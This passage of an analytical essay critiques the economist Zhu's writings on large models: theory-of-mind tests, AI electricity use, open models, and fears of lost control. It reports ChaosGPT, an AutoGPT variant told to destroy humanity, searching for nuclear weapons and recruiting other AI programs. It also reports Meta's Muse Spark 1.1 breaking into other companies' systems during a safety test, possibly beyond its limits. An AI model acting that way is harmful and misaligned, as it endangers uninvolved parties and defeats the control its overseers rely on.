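Zhu argues that large models gave AI the ability to think in a way that is both similar to human thought and very different from it. As proof, he cites AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. But AlphaGo was a specialised game program, and Zhu's chronology places it under deep learning, two years before large models. If AlphaGo could already think, machine thought did not begin with large models.

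He then cites the Harvard psychologist David Perkins, who divided intelligence into three parts. Neural intelligence is the efficiency of the nervous system, which weakens without use. Experiential intelligence is the knowledge a person has built up in different fields, and reflective intelligence is the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Zhu asserts that large models have all three and concludes that they are a new carrier of "high IQ".

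The conclusion doesn't follow, because every healthy person has all three parts and most people, by definition, have an average IQ. Models also match the three parts only loosely. A model's parameters don't decay when nobody uses it, and its "experience" is mostly other people's writing. Reflection fits best, because a model that works through a problem in steps can sometimes catch its own mistakes, but Zhu doesn't make this argument.

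Two of his other parallels with the mind have similar problems. He calls large models a full application of Donald Hebb's theory of learning, which holds that a connection between nerve cells strengthens when one repeatedly stimulates the other. Engineers instead train large models by measuring errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them. He also finds elements of enactivism in generative models. Enactivists hold that a mind arises from a living body acting in its surroundings, and a text model has no such body. The connection looks closer in Chinese because the usual name for enactivism (生成主義) begins with the same word as "generative" AI (生成式).

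### Two numbers from one WeChat account

As evidence of machine thought, Zhu reports in the essay that experts at Johns Hopkins University tested humans and GPT-4 on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. He says humans scored about 87 per cent in some tests, while GPT-4 scored 100. His note cites a post by the WeChat account Xinzhiyuan (新智元), with a headline about GPT-4 "crushing" humans.

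The original study, Moghaddam and Honey's *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023), is more careful. It used 16 short stories, mostly about mistaken beliefs. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and her sister borrows them and puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah still expects to find them under the dress. Each model answered every question 20 times, starting afresh each time, and its 320 answers were marked by hand.

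GPT-4 got nearly 80 per cent right when it received only the story and the question, which was worse than people did. It reached 100 per cent after the researchers added two solved examples and an instruction to think step by step. The human participants had 18 seconds to read each story and then answered yes or no on a new screen that did not show the story. Zhu mentions the prompting but leaves out GPT-4's lower score without it. The researchers wanted to find out how much prompting helps, and they said they could not tell from their data whether a model has a mental faculty for understanding other minds.

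GPT-4 did less well on a wider range of questions. In *ToMBench* (2024), it trailed people by more than ten percentage points overall, although it beat them on the false-belief stories that made up most of the Johns Hopkins test. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind: giving the same answers as people, and reaching them by the same mental process. Zhu's phrase about thinking that is similar and yet different fits only the first meaning. The models tested have since been replaced, so the results help assess what Zhu could reasonably claim in 2023, not what AI can do now.

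Zhu's note on electricity cites two sources, one of which is again Xinzhiyuan. He wrote that AI accounted for about 3 per cent of the world's energy use and would, by extrapolation, use 15 per cent of the world's electricity by 2025. The two percentages are not comparable, since energy also includes the fuel burned in cars, furnaces and boilers, and he doesn't show how he got from one to the other.

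Zhu's forecast of 15 per cent would have been nearly nine times too high even if data centres had run nothing but AI, and they also handle email, video and banking. *The endgame of computing power is electricity* (Zhao, Qin and Fan, 2025), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin Weekly, gives the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of world electricity demand. World demand was therefore about 27,700 terawatt-hours. It grew by 3 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, to roughly 28,500. Fifteen per cent of that is almost 4,300 terawatt-hours, but all data centres together used 485 that year, or about 1.7 per cent of demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

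He was right about the direction. Enlit, an energy industry outlet, reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. But the IEA expects all data centres to use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030.

### Open models and new knowledge

Zhu also predicted that any competition with open-source large models was "doomed to fail". Developers can download and adapt open models, and Zhu thought the training data had to be open too. His example was Meta's LLaMA. He wrote in a note that the model had leaked in March 2023 and that the leak unexpectedly led to a number of services like ChatGPT.

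By December 2026 this prediction had failed. The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep them closed, and the best open models are some months behind. Open models such as DeepSeek in China did become serious competitors, and many users prefer cheap models they can run themselves. But Zhu had said that closed models must lose, and ChatGPT alone has over a billion weekly users.

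Zhu argues that large models change knowledge in seven ways. AI produces knowledge, alone or with people. Knowledge takes the form of graphs that link things by their relations. Machines gain access to tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. Chatbots gradually replace search engines. Machine inference, based on logic and algorithms, works alongside human judgement based on experience. New knowledge appears faster. Models assist at every level of mental work, from remembering to creating.

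Not all of this is new or well supported. Google was using a knowledge graph in its search engine by 2012. Zhu says that AI grasps tacit knowledge easily but gives no example. He could have used grammar, which large models learn from text without anyone stating the rules.

Only the first change could justify calling large models a watershed. In 2023 Zhu offered no discovery by a large model as evidence, so his claim was a forecast. In *科學的科學* (2024) ("The science of sciences"), he went further and wrote that AI could become a knowing subject and even surpass humans. A model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Zhu cited in his December speech, is the kind of evidence he had lacked. The problem had been open since 1859, so the model could not have copied a solution from its training data. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities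 that maintain the proof-checking software, certified the proof as correct after several independent checks.

Levent Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their collaboration best fits the second half of Zhu's formula, in which people and AI produce knowledge together. The proof also comes from mathematics, which has an unusually strict test of truth. No program can check an interpretation of the Industrial Revolution line by line, and Zhu warned that models invent false statements. In history or economics, a model's output becomes knowledge only after somebody finds a way to verify it, and for now people often do that work.

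## From friendly competition to fear of lost control

In the seventh part of his June essay, on "turning people into tools" (人的工具化), Zhu writes that large models threaten more than jobs. The harsher question is whether humans will sooner or later become the models' *gongjuren* (工具人, "tool people"), slang for people whom others use for their own ends. He then asks whether an AI that learned to reason might cross a line, for reasons nobody understood, and harm or even exterminate humanity.

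### Four dangers and the evidence for them

Zhu runs four dangers together in about three pages, although his evidence for them is very uneven.

This part of the essay takes its title from the idea that people will end up serving models, but that idea has the least support. Zhu never defines a tool person or describes anyone who has become one. He lists fields that large models are disrupting, from linguistics and education to international relations, and takes Worldcoin as a sign that AI is entering finance, but none of these examples involves a person serving a machine. Food-delivery riders, whose apps set their routes and deadlines, are a better example that Chinese readers already knew, although those apps did not need large models.

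Zhu's warning about errors is more convincing. Chatbots make fluent mistakes, usually called hallucinations, and Zhu thinks these could mislead people in their decisions and behaviour. He gives no example, but hardly anyone in 2023 disputed that chatbots made things up. He also doesn't need to assume that chatbots have goals of their own, only that users trust them.

Zhu mentions in a single clause that some people might join with AI against others. Later he refers to "dark and evil forces" that may be trying to change AI's direction, but does not identify them. He also cites a story from Tencent's news site, dated 9 April, to suggest that AI itself might turn on humanity. Somebody had adapted AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out, and had told the new version, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit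 other AI programs. The episode was a stunt, and searching the web does little to help anyone get a nuclear weapon. Since a person chose the goal, the story illustrates misuse at most.

The risk of misuse is also hard to reconcile with Zhu's enthusiasm for open models, a conflict he doesn't discuss. A malicious user can download such a model as easily as a scientist can, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

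Zhu's evidence for complete loss of control is mostly the opinions of famous people. He also quotes the film *Ex Machina*, in which a character predicts that AIs will one day look back on humans as we look at fossils from the African plains. He then cites researchers in Lausanne who used AI to recover video images from brain signals. Zhu calls this a first step toward mind reading and adds that many people reportedly doubted the paper, but he doesn't mention that the signals came from mice. Neither the film nor the study is relevant to whether people could lose control of a model.

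Zhu could have made a better argument from his claim, earlier in the essay, that new abilities appear suddenly. If they do, tests on today's model can't guarantee that the next one will be safe. He comes close to this point when he repeats a warning about unpredictable "black box" models, but he never connects the warning to his own account of emergence.

### Regret, Pandora's box and Mars

Zhu took that warning from an open letter in which Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called for a pause. He then turned to Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on deep learning he had praised earlier in the essay. Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said he partly regretted his life's work, but consoled himself that someone else would have done it anyway. He feared that humans might be only a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

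This reminded Zhu of Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer, who, he writes, regretted their part in nuclear weapons and resented seeing them become bargaining chips in the Cold War. The comparison is meant to show that the people who understand a technology best may come to fear it. It fits Einstein fairly well, since he signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to support nuclear research and later called that a mistake. It fits Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb, less well. He spoke of having blood on his hands, but in 1960 he said he did not regret his share in its technical success. Hinton's alarm deserves attention because of what he knows, but he was worried about something that had not happened, while Einstein and Oppenheimer were looking back on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

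Zhu may also exaggerate how much Hinton's view had changed. He contrasts the resignation with Hinton's remark, when GPT-4 came out, that the model was humanity's butterfly, which Zhu reads as high praise. But in that image people are the caterpillar, which doesn't survive the change, so the remark is close to Hinton's later fear that humans are a passing phase.

Zhu cites Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* to show that the fear of machines replacing people at every level is much older than ChatGPT. However, he leaves out the part of the book most relevant to his theme. Wiener protested against using people far below their abilities, such as by chaining them to an oar or making them repeat one factory task endlessly. In practice, this is how people are turned into tools, and Wiener blamed those who organise the work. Zhu also says, in one sentence and without a source, that the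 physicist Stephen Hawking feared AI might destroy humanity.

If AI is another Pandora's box, Zhu writes, very probably nobody can close it again. This is much more pessimistic than the nuclear comparison. Governments never abolished nuclear weapons, but they did agree on limits to testing and on inspections to slow their spread. Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy an open model. Pandora's box is therefore the better image for models already in circulation. The nuclear precedent is more useful for the largest new models, which need many specialised chips and a lot of power, but Zhu draws no lesson from it.

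Zhu's best-known line on policy is that stopping AI might be rational but will not happen. It follows his account of Hinton, and his note cites a summary of Hinton's views on Sina Finance. Zhu is therefore passing on Hinton's position, although his remark about Pandora suggests that he shared it. He gives no reason in 2023 why nobody would stop, but Hinton's consolation contains one. A researcher or company that stops alone gives up its position, and the danger remains because others carry on.

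The only remedy Zhu himself proposes in this part is to leave "seeds". He writes that humanity has fewer and fewer choices and must not give up on restoring people's human worth, and that migration to Mars at least shows this kind of foresight. Settling a second planet would offer some protection against an asteroid or a nuclear war, but much less against AI, because settlers would depend on computers for air and water, and a radio signal from Earth reaches Mars in minutes.

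Zhu says almost nothing about rules or safety research. The open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with shared safety rules overseen by outside experts. It also called for regulators and public money for safety research. Zhu describes it only as a call to pause AI development. He does repeat that people should cooperate to prevent disorderly development, but that comes from the same summary of Hinton. He explicitly asks for a policy response to only one problem, AI's energy use.

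His conclusion comes closer to a technical proposal. It suggests that designers use cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, so that models can adapt to human feedback. But OpenAI had already used human feedback to train ChatGPT, and he doesn't ask whether it would still work once a model could produce answers that its human judges couldn't check.

### Why the tone changed

In March, Zhu spoke to Xia and Xie about friendly competition and asked for new regulation. By June he was far more worried and made fewer proposals.

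The dates suggest that Zhu changed his tone in response to news that came after the interview. The interview was in circulation by 15 March, one day after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Zhu does not mention that model in it. He dates the open letter to 29 March. The ChaosGPT item appeared on 9 April, and the *New York Times* reported Hinton's departure on 1 May. Apart from Wiener's book, every source in the notes to the seventh part comes from April or May, so Zhu could not have cited any of them in the interview. He had also said in March only that talk of a threat was premature "for now", so he could change his tone after two months of alarming news without contradicting himself.

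The other explanation is that he or his editors suited the message to the outlet. China News Service is state-owned and printed only excerpts from the interview. Thorbecke (2025) writes in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, a Bloomberg opinion column, that Beijing had spent years trying to suppress the topic of AI's harm to society. She was responding to a rare public warning from Chen Deli of DeepSeek. If she is right, a state agency had good reason to prefer a reassuring economist.

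But the subject can't have been entirely off limits. Xia and Xie themselves asked about fraud, misuse and unemployment. Zhu's notes also show that large mainland websites were publishing much darker material that spring. Tencent carried the story of ChaosGPT, and Sina carried Hinton's fears. By July 2026 the theme was official policy. Bai Xueshi, a columnist for the business outlet Caixin, quotes Xi Jinping's call at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai to keep AI under human control at all times.

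Zhu's talk in Guangzhou on 25 May gives some support to the idea that his tone depended on where he published. The latest dated item in his notes on danger had appeared twelve days earlier, so he knew the alarming news by then, yet none of it appears in the short published report. He may have kept his fears for the Hong Kong journal, which had more room. But when he wrote for that journal again a year later, he did not express them. The events of spring 2023 therefore explain more of the change than the choice of outlet does, though both probably mattered. Zhu is not known to have explained the change himself.

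### From "science of sciences" to a "new species"

In that second essay, *科學的科學* (June 2024), Zhu argues that AI is becoming a "science of sciences" that supports all the others. He discusses logic, linguistics, psychology and neurobiology in turn, and says AI has the potential to become a knowing subject and surpass humans.

Much of the argument rests on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can carry out any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules. Zhu concludes from this that human intelligence as a whole is equivalent to such a machine. That conclusion also requires the premise that all thinking consists of following such rules. Zhu knows that the logician Kurt Gödel rejected this premise for the mind, even though Gödel accepted that the brain works much like a digital computer. Zhu responds by asking whether large models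 might prove Gödel wrong, without establishing the premise.

Several of Zhu's predictions would have fitted the fears of 2023. He expects AI to develop a psychology of its own and says nobody can yet foresee whether its emotions will come to dominate the world. He also describes a growing imbalance in which AI can read human language while people don't need to understand the machine's language. Anyone who hopes to supervise the machine does need to understand its language, or find another way to check what it is doing. Zhu treats the imbalance as a development in linguistics and doesn't raise the question of control.

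Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, reached a related idea in 2025 through a different argument. He rejects the view that AI progresses smoothly from narrow AI to general intelligence and then superintelligence. One of the breaks he identifies comes when a tool becomes an agent, and another when a superintelligent agent becomes a subject of knowledge. Zhu had already seen the potential for such a subject in the AI of 2024.

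Zhu developed his views on superintelligence in his 2025 book *第三种存在* ("The Third Existence"). In his September 2026 interview with Zhang Rui, the one with "a new economic species" in its headline, he predicted that within three to five years AI agents, which don't consume as people do, would be the main contributors to labour productivity. Asked to compare this transition with the one he had helped shape in the 1980s, he said that earlier progress had aimed to let people live better and to affirm their worth, but that people now had to recognise that AI was challenging their position in every respect.

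This is the closest he has come to the theme of June 2023 in his recent interviews and speeches, but he drew practical conclusions from it. He conceded that AI was replacing more and more jobs and expected the friction to pass after a transition, as it had before. He wanted the state to raise welfare standards, narrow the gap between rich and poor and guarantee everyone a basic living, mainly so that households would feel secure enough to spend. He also said that the entrepreneur of the future would first manage AI technology and then "the community of machines and people". Zhu offered this as management advice, though a reader of the June essay might see tool people in that order of priorities.

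In Hefei in December, according to Zhang Rui, Zhu said that AI had become more than a tool and was approaching a closed loop in which it improves itself. This time he also explained why nobody stops. Laboratories compete for the technical lead, and geopolitics makes it hard to slow down even when people see the risk. As an economist, he added that years of cheap money since 2008 had left more capital than there were projects to invest in, and technology companies absorbed it. That helps explain the pace of investment, but Zhu also told his audience that the cost of waiting was rising, and investors who act on this advice will add to the pressure he described.

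### The fears of 2023 in 2026

Zhu worried that some people would use AI against others, but he did not explain how this would happen or how to prevent it. The economist Kaushik Basu gave a more specific warning in November 2026, saying that a few people could use AI to control society, as 第一财经 reported. Basu is concerned about ownership, so he proposes reforms that would spread shares in companies much more widely.

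In a case from the summer of 2026, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into other companies' systems during a safety test, according to *The Information*, which cited people familiar with the matter. This account comes from a one-sentence summary in *More CEO-AI News* (2026), a Hong Kong list of technology news, which doesn't explain what the testers had told the model to do. The model may have ignored its limits, or it may have pursued a hacking exercise further than anyone intended. Either way, the test affected companies that should have had no part in it, which makes it considerably more serious than ChaosGPT's web searches.

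Hinton was still warning about AI in December 2025, when he criticised some technology companies on CNN for failing to take the risks seriously, according to *More CEO-AI News* (2025). Whereas Hinton left Google, the Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in July 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. He won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, the same month. A year earlier, as Bai notes, he had published a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to human extinction. Bai gives no reason for the move to OpenAI, and Tsimerman may well hope to make the company's models safer.
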